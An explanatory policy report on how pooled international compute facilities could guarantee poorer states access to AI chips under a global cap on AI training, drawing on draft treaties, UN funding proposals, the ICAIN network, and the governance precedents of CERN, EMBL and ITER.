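# Pooled international compute facilities as a guarantee of access under a global cap on AI training

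## What is a pooled compute facility, and why would a global cap call for one?

A pooled compute facility is a stock of AI computing power that several states jointly own or govern and that users from all of those states can use. It can occupy one site or several, and the country where a site is located is called its host state. Some designs would give users chip time to run their own programs, while others would give them the use of a finished AI model. States are interested in such facilities partly because an international agreement might limit how much computing power can be used to train AI. A country with few chips might reasonably worry about what access it would have under such an agreement, and a guaranteed share in a pooled facility is one possible way to address that concern.

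No global cap on AI training is in force, and nobody has built a shared facility under one. By December 2026, the US and China had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Berkowitz (2026) reported in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They had also agreed in Shenzhen in November to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Claims about how a cap would work therefore rest on draft treaties and arithmetic. The figures for who holds the world's chips are firmer, but they are still estimates.

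### Chips, operations and training runs

In AI, compute means the computing power used to train or run systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips that do simple arithmetic in enormous quantity, with each operation counted as one FLOP (a floating-point operation). The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, so ten chips working for a hundred days and a hundred chips working for ten days produce runs of the same size. These totals have more than twenty digits, so they are usually written as powers of ten. A run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times as large as one of 10^22.

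Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert stocks of chips into H100-equivalents instead of just counting them. One H100-equivalent is the performance of a single H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia.

Training builds or changes a model, and inference runs a finished one. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, likens training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. The cost of writing is the same however many people read the book, while the cost of printing grows with the readership. According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can then run it. Those few chips run one copy, and serving a whole country takes a great many copies. So a state that never trains a model still needs chips for inference,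 or access to someone else's.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published draft of a cap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that thinks AI far beyond human ability is likely to cause human extinction, and they wrote the draft to stop anyone from building it. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval, for which the developer hands over its training code and gives supervised access to its data, and inspectors may then monitor the run. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Existing models may stay in use, but any further training of them must stay under 10^23 FLOP. No one may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored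 site.

Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, and a negotiated treaty would surely have different ones. They assume that a training run uses 8-bit arithmetic and gets half of the chip's top speed, which they consider realistic but optimistic. Each H100 then does about 10^15 useful operations per second. At that rate, sixteen H100s would take 625,000 seconds, or a little over a week, to do 10^22 operations. A thousand would reach 10^24 in a million seconds, or just under 12 days.

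| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 72 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 3 hours |

The bottom row is a little unrealistic because very large clusters lose time moving data between chips. Training in 16-bit arithmetic would take twice as long in every row, because an H100 runs at half the speed in that format.

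The top row shows why Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s. A group with an unmonitored cluster of that size can reach the lower threshold in a week but would need two years to reach the banned zone. They also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, and very few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

### What a cap might limit

People use "cap" for restrictions that have little in common, and the choice among them decides whether a poor country has anything to fear.

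A per-run cap, such as the ban at 10^24 FLOP, limits the compute that may go into training any one model. It does not limit the number of models or chips, so the owner of 1,000 H100s could train about thirty models a year up to that limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out an earlier draft treaty with the same ceiling and regulation from 10^21 FLOP upward. Despite its title, it too limits the compute used to train each model rather than the world's total compute.

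A total-compute cap would limit the stock of AI chips that all states together may hold or use. To enforce it, states would presumably have to divide the total into national quotas. This cap would be much less targeted than a per-run cap, because chips have many uses. Frontier labs do not yet use most AI compute, according to an estimate by Josh You (2026) published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, so a limit on the whole stock would affect much more than frontier training. Scher and colleagues do not propose national quotas. The closest provision in their draft would give an Executive Council led by the United States and China the power to limit the yearly production of AI chips. Production could then cover the replacement of old chips and "modest expansion for approved applications". The draft does not specify which countries would get the expansion.

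A cluster limit restricts how many chips anyone may put together without supervision. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a location, are connected by fast links, or work together on one job, and it also counts their memory. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit. States would have 120 days to find all such clusters and bring them into declared facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Ownership need not change. A large data centre could stay where it is under its present owner, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

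All of these numbers would change over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Barnett collects estimates of this saving that range from threefold to sixtyfold each year. Miotti therefore expects the ceilings to fall, and Scher and colleagues mention that the cluster limit might have to drop from 16 chips to 8. A small state should expect to have less room outside the monitored system later than it has at the start.

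### Who has the chips

The newest figures for each country's share of AI compute come from customs records and estimates of domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 was in the United States by October 2026 and about 10% was in China, including the chips that China makes for itself, which leaves roughly 18% for everyone else. The American lead is growing, since the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), who uses the same data in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

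Older estimates of China's share were higher. The essay on the OECD's site put the United States at nearly three-quarters in October 2025, China at 15% and Europe at 5%. Epoch AI also put China at 15% in May 2025, but that figure came from a survey of large clusters, whereas the newer work follows chips across borders. Because the methods differ, it would not be safe to infer that China's share fell by a third in a year.

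 It would not be safe because the two methods measure different things.

Counting compute by owner gives different shares from counting it by location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever their data centres stood, while Chinese companies owned just over 5%. A treaty that based quotas on present holdings would have to choose between the two methods, and the choice could double or halve China's quota. Smuggling adds a further problem, because China would have to declare smuggled chips to claim a quota for them. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illicitly by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of about a third of all the compute in the country.

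Even the rich countries among the rest have little compute. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, found no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to hold less computing power than a single cluster in Indiana that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic. Within countries, too, university researchers often cannot get the compute that company laboratories use every day, even where the national total is large.

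### What a cap would do to latecomers

At present, a country that has fallen behind can buy more chips if it has the money and export controls allow the sale. The market is expanding fast enough to make this a real option. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI compute has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Sales have grown more slowly of late, by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

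The world's stock of AI chips was estimated at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. Suppose that it grows 2.5 times in a year, to 50 million. A latecomer that bought 1% of the new chips would go from nothing to 300,000, and nobody else would have to give up any. At the 2025 price of an H100, this would cost over $9 billion, so only wealthy latecomers could do it.

Suppose instead that states freeze the stock at 20 million chips and set quotas in proportion to current holdings, using Epoch AI's shares by location. The United States gets 14.4 million, China gets 2 million, and all other countries divide 3.6 million among themselves. A state with 1,000 chips keeps 1,000 chips. It may replace them as they wear out, but it can add to them only if another state gives up part of its quota or the parties agree to raise the total. The gap between states, which arose in the market, would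 then be written into law. Quotas could follow a different formula, but a cap would be pointless without the states that hold the most chips, and those states would be unlikely to accept a formula that took most of their chips away.

A per-run cap works differently, and in one respect it favours latecomers. If nobody may train above 10^24 FLOP, 1,000 H100s can train the largest legal new model in 12 days. That is one chip in every 20,000 of the world's stock. The chips alone would have cost some $31 million in 2025, a serious sum for a poor country but far less than it costs to compete at today's frontier. But Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and their draft lets the owners go on using them. Developers have released many of these for anyone to download, but a newcomer could not legally train an equal of the others by the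 same methods. A per-run cap also does not help latecomers with inference, which needs more chips as the number of users grows.

The cluster limit is the part of the draft agreement that would affect a small state most directly. Sixteen chips cannot run AI services for a country, and they would need two years for a single training run at the ceiling. Any larger cluster has to be part of the monitored system. A member state could have its own declared site, and the draft presumes approval for sales of AI chips to members. But no member could buy chipmaking machines without the Executive Council's consent, so a country that hoped to end its dependence on foreign suppliers by building its own chip industry might be unable to. Members must also keep their chips in few enough places for inspectors to monitor, and must merge sites on request. One facility shared by ten small countries would be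 much easier to supervise than a few hundred chips in each of them. This is probably the best practical argument for a pool under this kind of agreement, since the draft does not forbid any of the ten to own chips.

States outside the agreement would fare worse. Under the draft, members would by default refuse to sell them AI chips, and the commentary raises the possibility of barring them from renting chips in member countries or using models over the internet. Scher and colleagues see the right to own and make chips as a reason to join, along with security benefits and "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use".

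That phrase is the closest their draft comes to a pooled facility. It appears in the discussion of strategy, not among the duties in the treaty text, and it doesn't specify whose infrastructure would be used, how much of it, at what price, or what a member could do if access stopped. Miotti did put a promise into a treaty article, but it only commits the parties to collaborate in good faith on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. A government deciding whether to give up its freedom to buy and build could not base its plans on either sentence. A pooled facility would at least offer it a definite number of chips, at a known place, under rules it had helped write.

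## Who has proposed shared international compute, and what has been built?

One small network for sharing compute internationally, backed by two European supercomputers, has run pilot projects since 2024. Everything else is a proposal, and none of the proposals for getting computing power to poorer countries is part of a plan to cap AI training.

Some proposals would provide computing power to countries and researchers who have hardly any. Others would let fairly rich countries pool their money and engineers to train models that compete with American and Chinese ones. Advocates of both often compare their plans to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund jointly, so readers can learn little about a proposal's purpose from the phrase "CERN for AI".

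### The United Nations fund

The proposal with the longest official record came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts advising UN Secretary-General António Guterres on governing the technology. In September 2024 they recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". It would give countries in different regions enough capacity to see what AI could do for them, adapt models to local needs and join international projects. The experts also wanted governments and companies to make non-financial contributions, partly through a network for developing capacity.

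The General Assembly had asked for ways to finance such work, and Guterres replied in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). His proposed Global Fund for AI would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and spend two to four years on a first group of countries. Most would come from the lowest of his five tiers of "AI maturity", where electricity is unreliable and trained people and computing power are scarce. The fund could close once it had met its goals.

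Guterres models the fund on the multi-partner trust funds common in development aid. Donors pay into a single account, an administrator manages the money, and a steering committee makes operational decisions. Donors, UN bodies and recipient countries would sit on the committee, and independent technical panels would assess the projects. States could set this up without a treaty, which would save years of negotiation, but no state would then be obliged to contribute.

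It would also pool money rather than chips. Grants would pay for skills, data, models and computing power, and Guterres expects the poorest countries to combine a little local hardware with rented cloud services. A country might end up with a few servers at a university and an account with a foreign cloud company. That could be very useful, but the country would have no say in how the cloud company was run and no claim on anyone after the grant ended.

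The contributions in kind come closer to shared compute. Guterres suggests companies could provide computing credits or other services, at cost or below market rates, in exchange for access to new markets and talent. A matching service would pair these offers with requests from countries. He also invites states to set up centres for exchange and cooperation and link them in a UN-supported network. If some of those centres had chips and shared them with their neighbours, the network would be a pooled facility. But he gives no number of chips, and the access to computing infrastructure he mentions is "for experimental purposes".

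All contributions to the AI fund would be voluntary, and the most novel source looks weak. Large technology platforms might donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower. Guterres takes encouragement from the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health agency. The charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year. At that pace, the AI fund would need nearly eight years to raise $1 billion and about 23 to raise $3 billion.

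Bonds look more promising. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, gets part of its money from donor governments that sign legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells investors bonds backed by those pledges, so Gavi can spend the money at once. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the scheme's first five years. Guterres thinks similar bonds could pay for data centres. A binding pledge would suit a guarantee of access better than a donation would. However, chips become outdated within a few years, so a government that signed a 20-year pledge in 2027 could still be paying in 2047 for chips that went out of use a decade earlier. The method would work better for buildings and power lines, which last longer.

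Voluntary funds sometimes grow very large. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which Guterres also offers as a model, has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. It releases money as countries reach agreed targets. An AI fund could do the same, although "AI capacity" is probably harder to measure than the number of people on treatment.

Progress since then has been slow. Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* reports that in February 2026 Guterres told a summit in New Delhi that the fund's target was $3 billion, the top of his earlier range, and said this was less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue. Nine months later, a UN News story carried in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) still described the fund as one he "has proposed". Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so the next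 Secretary-General will have to decide whether to pursue it.

Other promises are far larger. In early 2025 an African summit resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund, and the European Union launched a 200 billion euro AI investment programme. In his July report Guterres warned that several such announcements had no clear source of money. He also calculated that even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still get nothing from the recent announcements. Many of the countries that the UN counts as vulnerable are small islands, and the idea of sharing chips has since had its most public hearing on a small island.

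### Proposals to share the chips themselves

On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries "a basic level of computing power" through shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs, such as the H100), according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). No other recent diplomatic meeting has come as close to endorsing a pooled facility.

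The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, but Xinhua attributes the proposal for GPU pools to participants and describes the Call as urging more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. The Chinese-language report by 谭 (2026), *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, describes the Call in the same way and puts attendance at more than 250 people from governments, technology companies, universities and civil society. Neither account gives a number of chips, a budget, a host state or a date. A recommendation from a meeting of that kind doesn't oblige any government to invest.

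A regional facility makes sense for small island states because one state could hardly keep a large cluster busy or employ the specialists to run it, while a dozen together might manage both. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. That would require chips on which users can run their own programs, so a subscription to someone else's chatbot would not be enough.

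*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes more fully how a pool could work. Its main authors belong to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. They suggest that states or multilateral bodies create a shared stock of compute, as European states did with physics equipment at CERN, and admit users according to agreed criteria, which might include where the users are and whether their work would benefit low- and middle-income countries. They think the intended users should help to write the criteria. They also think compute is good to share because it is flexible enough for different users to train small models, adapt existing models or run applications.

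They describe an option with no budget, site, membership or legal form. They also describe a simpler one, which is to subsidise computing time on commercial clouds for developers in poor countries. This would not require anyone to build a data centre, and users could take more or less computing time as their needs changed. The choice of cloud service matters because some services give users direct control of virtual machines, which suits people designing new kinds of model, while others provide ready-made tools for people who only want to build an application.

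Dennis and colleagues say one advantage of cloud access is that the provider can adjust or withdraw it as needed. Easy withdrawal benefits the provider, but it should worry a state that has agreed not to build its own large clusters. In a later discussion of coercion, they warn that powerful countries could use shared benefits to push weaker ones into policies against their interests. A jointly governed pool does not remove that danger, but it would make it harder for a single donor to cut off access.

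They also consider the objection that sharing schemes may be redundant because the market will spread AI quickly without them. This has some force, since chatbots from the leading companies were already available in most countries when they wrote. But foreign companies control those finished models, and a country that wants to train a model in its own languages needs something else. The objection would also lose much of its force under a strict cap, which would itself restrict the market.

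The Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy, held a workshop on a global alliance to make computing power more widely available. In the transcript, *Bridging the Compute Divide* (IGF, 2025), a speaker points out that there is a huge skills gap as well as a shortage of chips, above all in Africa. An alliance that followed Gavi's example would presumably combine the orders of many small countries, each of which has little bargaining power with chipmakers or cloud companies. This could get them a better price, but the alliance would still have to find people able to use what it bought.

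The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed, could host a compute pool. Thirty countries joined it before a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Barton's *China calls for cooperation on AI with foundation of WAICO*. Its stated purpose is collaboration on AI governance, which doesn't commit China or any other member to sharing chips.

### The network that has started work

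Unlike these other proposals, the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) has moved beyond planning. ETH Zurich (2024), a Swiss technical university, announced it in January 2024 with six other founders: the Swiss foreign ministry, the technical university in Lausanne (EPFL), the Swiss and Finnish national computing centres, ELLIS, a European association of AI researchers, and Data Science Africa, a network of African data scientists. The Swiss centre brought its Alps supercomputer, and the Finnish centre brought LUMI, which it hosts for a group of European countries.

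ICAIN supports projects that researchers propose themselves. Each project must serve the UN's development goals, and researchers may use only resources that they could not get otherwise. They must publish the results and be open about their models and training data. According to *The International Computation and AI Network*, a page from the Finnish centre CSC, the pilot projects include better weather prediction for African farming, a smartphone tool for spotting plant disease early, and AI models for humanitarian work.

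These are sensible uses of a supercomputer, and the pilots are the best evidence so far that countries can share AI compute across continents. They provide little evidence about whether shared compute can guarantee access. The founders promised no one a fixed share of either machine, and the centres that run the machines still control them. Only one of the seven founders comes from outside Europe, and only one is part of a national government. The publication rules suit a university project, but a ministry that wanted to process medical records, or a company with a product to protect, would probably have to find compute elsewhere.

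The founders planned to draft governance rules and secure money during 2024, and to complete the organisation by 2025. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, listed a partnership in which AI Singapore, Singapore's national AI programme, uses a Swiss-made language model to develop AI for Southeast Asia. Switzerland shared a finished model that others could adapt, which is much cheaper than sharing chip time because any number of people can use a copy.

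Much larger public schemes, such as the European Union's EuroHPC supercomputers and the US National AI Research Resource, operate within rich countries. Dennis and colleagues worry that these may widen the gap between countries, since the researchers who benefit already have more than most.

### Plans to build at the frontier together

The most expensive plan, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, has little to do with poorer countries. It is a "CERN for AI" in which European countries would develop advanced and trustworthy AI together, and the think tank estimates it would cost 30 to 35 billion euros over the first three years. The European Commission has chosen a much smaller project, RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), to bring together computing power, data and training for scientists who use AI. Supporters of the bigger plan complain that RAISE falls short,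 and they are right if the goal is to match the leading American companies. But RAISE is a service for scientists, and it could succeed at that without training a frontier model.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a wider partnership among what it calls bridge powers, countries outside the United States and China that have some real strength in AI. They would share pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. This stage suits sharing because it is very expensive and produces a general model, which each country could then adapt to its own languages and industries for much less. The partners would also combine their specialised data and pay jointly for cleaning and expert labelling, since most of the other data that frontier developers use is already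 public.

The group's most striking figure is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries outside the United States and China. A Canadian who has spent ten years at a company in San Francisco would therefore count among the 87. In its blueprint, the group hopes that countries could "call home" such people with an inspiring project and enough money. Some would no doubt come, but it is much harder to know whether enough would leave the best-equipped laboratories in the world.

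According to the paper, bridge powers could produce frontier models within a few years, but keeping up with a moving frontier would probably take significantly more investment. That is a serious problem for any group of governments, because they tend to agree on budgets years in advance, and funding that would get them near the frontier in one year may leave them well behind it two years later.

### What the money would buy

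The table shows how many H100s each budget would buy at the 2025 price, roughly $31,000 each based on figures from Scher and colleagues, and compares that number with the world stock of about 20 million. For simplicity, it treats one euro as one dollar.

| Plan | Status in December 2026 | Money | H100s, if all of it went on chips | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI | Proposed | $1–3 billion | 32,000–96,000 | 0.2–0.5% |
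| Regional GPU pools (Bridgetown) | Proposed | No sum announced | – | – |
| ICAIN | Pilots since 2024 | No sum announced at launch | – | – |
| "CERN for AI" (Centre for Future Generations) | Proposed | €30–35 billion | About 1 million | About 5% |

These are upper limits because they leave out the costs of power, cooling, networking, buildings and staff. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 96,000 of them need up to about 67 megawatts before cooling. If the UN fund instead rented H100s at $2 an hour each, with everything included, $3 billion would pay for about 57,000 chips for three years. Newer chips do more work for the same money, which helps a little, but everyone else benefits from them too. If the world's stock grows from 20 million to 50 million chips in a year, it gains 96,000 chips in a little over a day on average.

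The UN fund also has to pay for things other than chips. If it raised $3 billion and spent a quarter of that on chips, it could buy 24,000. The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable in some way, so an equal division would give each of them about 260 chips, which would be almost useless for frontier AI development.

These chips would be worth much more under a cap on each training run. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 260 H100s take about 45 days to reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations in their draft treaty. Each of the 92 countries could therefore train about eight models of that size a year, if it had the electricity and the people. A sum that looks far too small to compete without a cap would then be enough to train models as large as anyone is allowed to.

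By the same figures, 24,000 H100s pooled in one place could finish such a run in about 12 hours. Each country's equal share would still be eight runs a year, but a research team would have its result the next morning instead of six weeks later, and could correct a mistake and try again. Countries that weren't ready to use their turns could pass them to others, whereas chips in 92 separate buildings would often stand idle. Several regional pools would get most of this benefit. Large clusters work less efficiently, so the gain in speed would be somewhat smaller in practice, but probably still large.

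None of this solves the problem of inference, because a few hundred chips will not put AI in every school and clinic.

### How the proposals would fit a cap

A per-run cap would restrict the frontier plans most. The "CERN for AI" budget would buy enough chips to reach 10^24 operations in about 17 minutes, after which the laboratory would have to stop training that model and start another. It could still do useful research, but not the research that justifies its cost. Some authors would exempt a single international laboratory from the cap, as in the MAGIC proposal, but its purpose would be to keep the most dangerous work in one place rather than to give every country computing time.

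A cap on the world's total stock of chips would cause problems for the UN fund and the regional pools, because their backers assume that anyone with money can buy hardware. If states froze the stock, $3 billion might buy nothing unless the treaty set chips aside for the purpose. Even the milder limit on chip production in the draft by Scher and colleagues could force the fund to bid against the world's richest companies for a limited supply.

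Guterres does not mention a limit on compute in his plan for the fund. In Bridgetown, according to Xinhua, participants asked for both the regional pools and an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. But human control can mean many things besides a cap, and reports from the summit do not describe either request as conditional on the other. Proposals for caps have been equally vague about shared compute.

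Dennis and colleagues come closest to combining shared compute with a cap on training. They suggest that a leading AI state might share compute partly because it could tie access to compliance with safety rules, and so persuade more countries to take part. They don't propose a cap, but the bargain could be extended to one. It might also attract more money than an appeal to generosity. A government that gives to the UN fund today can hope for development abroad and perhaps some new customers. Under a cap, it would be paying for the cooperation of countries whose refusal could defeat the agreement. The weakness is that a state that depends on the shared compute can see the condition as pressure, even if the state offering it considers the exchange fair.

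Such a bargain would need a different kind of institution from the one Guterres has designed. He wants voluntary contributions for a limited period, with an exit strategy, which is reasonable for a development programme. But a country that joined a cap would give up its freedom to build for as long as the cap lasted, so it could not sensibly accept in return a grant that might end after four years.

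## What do CERN, EMBL and ITER show about running a shared facility?

Governments have paid for shared research facilities under treaties since the 1950s, and those treaties bind them for much longer than an aid grant would. CERN collects dues from 25 states under a convention that took effect in 1954. EMBL, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, borrowed much of that convention in 1973. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has seven parties, including China, Russia and the United States. All three are good evidence of how states behave when they share an expensive machine, though weaker evidence for a machine that is useful for almost everything.

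### CERN

CERN's members share particle accelerators, which collide beams of particles so that physicists can study the results. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) makes CERN a legal person that can own its machines, so no member can take back a magnet it helped to pay for. CERN's staff may not accept instructions from any government.

CERN's members pay according to national income, averaged over three years, and the governing Council can lower the dues of a country with low income per person. CERN lists total dues of 1.23 billion Swiss francs for 2026, of which Germany pays 252 million (20.4%) and Estonia pays 2.1 million (0.17%). New members also pay something towards existing machines, which reduces the other members' dues.

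Associate membership of CERN is cheaper than full membership. Nine countries have it, including Brazil, India and Pakistan, and Cyprus is an associate on its way to full membership. India pays 19 million francs, while Italy, a full member with a smaller economy, pays 119 million. Associates have no vote, and their companies can win CERN contracts only up to a ceiling. In June 2022 the Council excused Ukraine, an associate at war, from the second instalment of that year's dues, and the full members covered the missing 500,000 francs, according to a later CERN resolution.

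CERN also tracks how much of its spending goes to firms in each member state. It divides each member's share of supply contracts by its share of the budget, and the CERN page *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* classes a member as "poorly balanced" if the result is below 1. A finance ministry can therefore hope that some of its dues will come back as orders for local firms. An AI facility could offer much less of this, because most of its budget would go to a few chip suppliers. Countries without a chip industry would be limited to contracts for buildings, cooling and power equipment.

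CERN's founders chose Geneva over Danish, Dutch and French sites, according to an informal history by Seifert. The Convention could not take effect until Switzerland and enough other states to cover 75% of the dues had ratified it, which ensured that the laboratory would have a host and funding. CERN has since spread across the border into France. Its Convention leaves host states' duties to separate agreements, which cover CERN's privileges and immunities and its special relations with each host.

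Seifert also argues that the United States backed CERN partly to slow the spread of nuclear weapons in Europe, because a laboratory without reactors could advance physics without helping anyone build a bomb. If so, CERN is a precedent for using a shared facility to draw states away from something dangerous, which is roughly what a compute pool under a cap would do. But Seifert describes the essay as a patchwork of inferences from 20 hours of research, so it is weak evidence.

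CERN may not do military work, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available, but neither rule gives outsiders a right to use the machines. Outsiders get access through cooperation agreements, which the CERN Council can let expire. Russia was never a member, but its institutes had worked at CERN for decades. The Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to an essay on the idea of a CERN for AI from Chatham House, a London policy institute. The Council then let the cooperation agreement expire on 30 November 2024, and several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their access. Russians who worked for institutes elsewhere could carry on, as could the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international body near Moscow that has its own agreement with CERN.

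Anyone in Russia can still read CERN's papers, but a country that relied on a compute pool would need access to the machines. It would be unwise for that country to depend on an agreement that the members could let expire. Full membership is much safer, because CERN can expel a member only if it has failed to fulfil its obligations and two-thirds of all the members agree.

### EMBL

Ten states signed EMBL's founding treaty at CERN on 10 May 1973. Its drafters modelled it on CERN's Convention, according to Europhysics News' *European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (1973). Much of the text, reprinted in EMBL's *Agreement establishing the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (2012), therefore resembles CERN's. The laboratory can own property, publishes its results and collects dues based on national income. The Council can reduce the dues of poor members, and of any member whose share would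 exceed 30%.

EMBL was supposed to do work that national institutes could not easily do, and it spread that work across several sites. The treaty fixed the headquarters in Heidelberg and allowed the Council to add sites elsewhere. From the beginning, the founders planned outstations at DESY, an accelerator laboratory in Hamburg, and at the Institut Laue-Langevin in Grenoble, which has a powerful neutron source. Biologists wanted to use both, and EMBL did not have to build either. EMBL now has six sites in five countries. A compute pool could copy this by putting its chips in national supercomputing centres that already have power, cooling and engineers.

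EMBL's treaty commits it to providing visiting scientists with working space and research facilities. Outside researchers apply for time on its instruments, and experts choose among the applications because two teams can't use the same X-ray beam at once. EMBL's databases are open to anyone with an internet connection, since serving one more reader takes almost no extra resources. Chip time is limited like time on the X-ray beam, while a downloadable model is more like a database. Formal cooperation with a non-member state is harder to get than access for individual researchers, because the Council must approve it unanimously.

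EMBL's members first committed for seven years. The Council also sets a minimum period of participation and a spending limit for that period, and it can change either only by unanimous vote. The laboratory can therefore plan ahead, and finance ministries know the most they will have to pay. A pool meant to compensate countries for giving up their own clusters would need at least this much certainty.

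### ITER

ITER's members want to show that nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, could be a practical source of energy. They are building a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets confine extremely hot gas. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) lets members contribute components and staff as well as cash. A domestic agency handles each member's contributions, so much of the money stays with that member's own industry.

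Europe pays almost half of ITER's construction cost and the other six members split the rest equally, according to contract text in Law Insider's *The ITER Project Clause Samples*. Each of the six pays about 9%, so India owes as much as the United States. Equal shares would exclude most of the countries that a compute pool is meant to help, though they may suit large economies like ITER's seven members.

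According to CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*, the members agreed in June 2005 to build the reactor at Cadarache in France. Japan had offered its own site but gave way in return for extra posts and contracts. As host, Europe must provide the support that the site needs, and it is the only party with no right to withdraw. The others can leave after ten years, but they still owe their share of the construction cost. When the experiments end, the ITER Organization will hand France the reactor and a fund for dismantling it.

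Outsiders need the consent of every ITER member, whether they want to join or only to cooperate. Kazakhstan's National Nuclear Center got approval for a technical collaboration. Russia, a full member, remains in the project despite EU sanctions. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes a dilemma in Brussels over ITER's continued reliance on Russian expertise and technology. The agreement has no article on expelling a party, and a project that needs a member's parts has a good reason to keep that member. A small state in a compute pool would have few parts to offer, but the larger states might still have a reason to keep it if they valued its compliance with the cap enough.

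ITER's schedule is its best-known failure. The dates come from CORDIS and from Barabaschi (2024), in *The ITER Project*, a presentation by ITER's Director-General.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2006 | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2016 | 2025 | 2034 |
| Magnets at full energy | – | 2033 | 2036 |
| Deuterium–tritium fuel | – | 2035 | 2039 |

The latest delay is less serious than the top row suggests. The 2016 plan would have begun with a brief low-energy test of little scientific value, while the new plan begins with 27 months of research on a more complete machine. Barabaschi therefore puts the delay since 2016 at three to four years for the important milestones. ITER will still start 18 years later than originally promised.

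In 2006 ITER's members expected construction to cost about 5 billion euros. In October 2025 the EU's auditors put Europe's contribution alone at 25.8 billion euros, up by 4.2 billion, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026). Inflation accounts for some of the difference. Nobody can give a precise total because members don't pay for their components through a common budget, as the Polish fusion institute IFPiLM mentions in *ITER's new project baseline*.

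Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* (2024) lists the pandemic, faulty components and a halt demanded by the French nuclear regulator among the causes of the latest delay. Management was already a problem in 2013, when an official assessment led by William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called for a quicker change of Director-General and closer alignment between the central organisation and the members' agencies. Poor alignment is a predictable weakness of contributions in kind, because the Director-General has to assemble the machine but the agencies that order the parts answer to their own governments.

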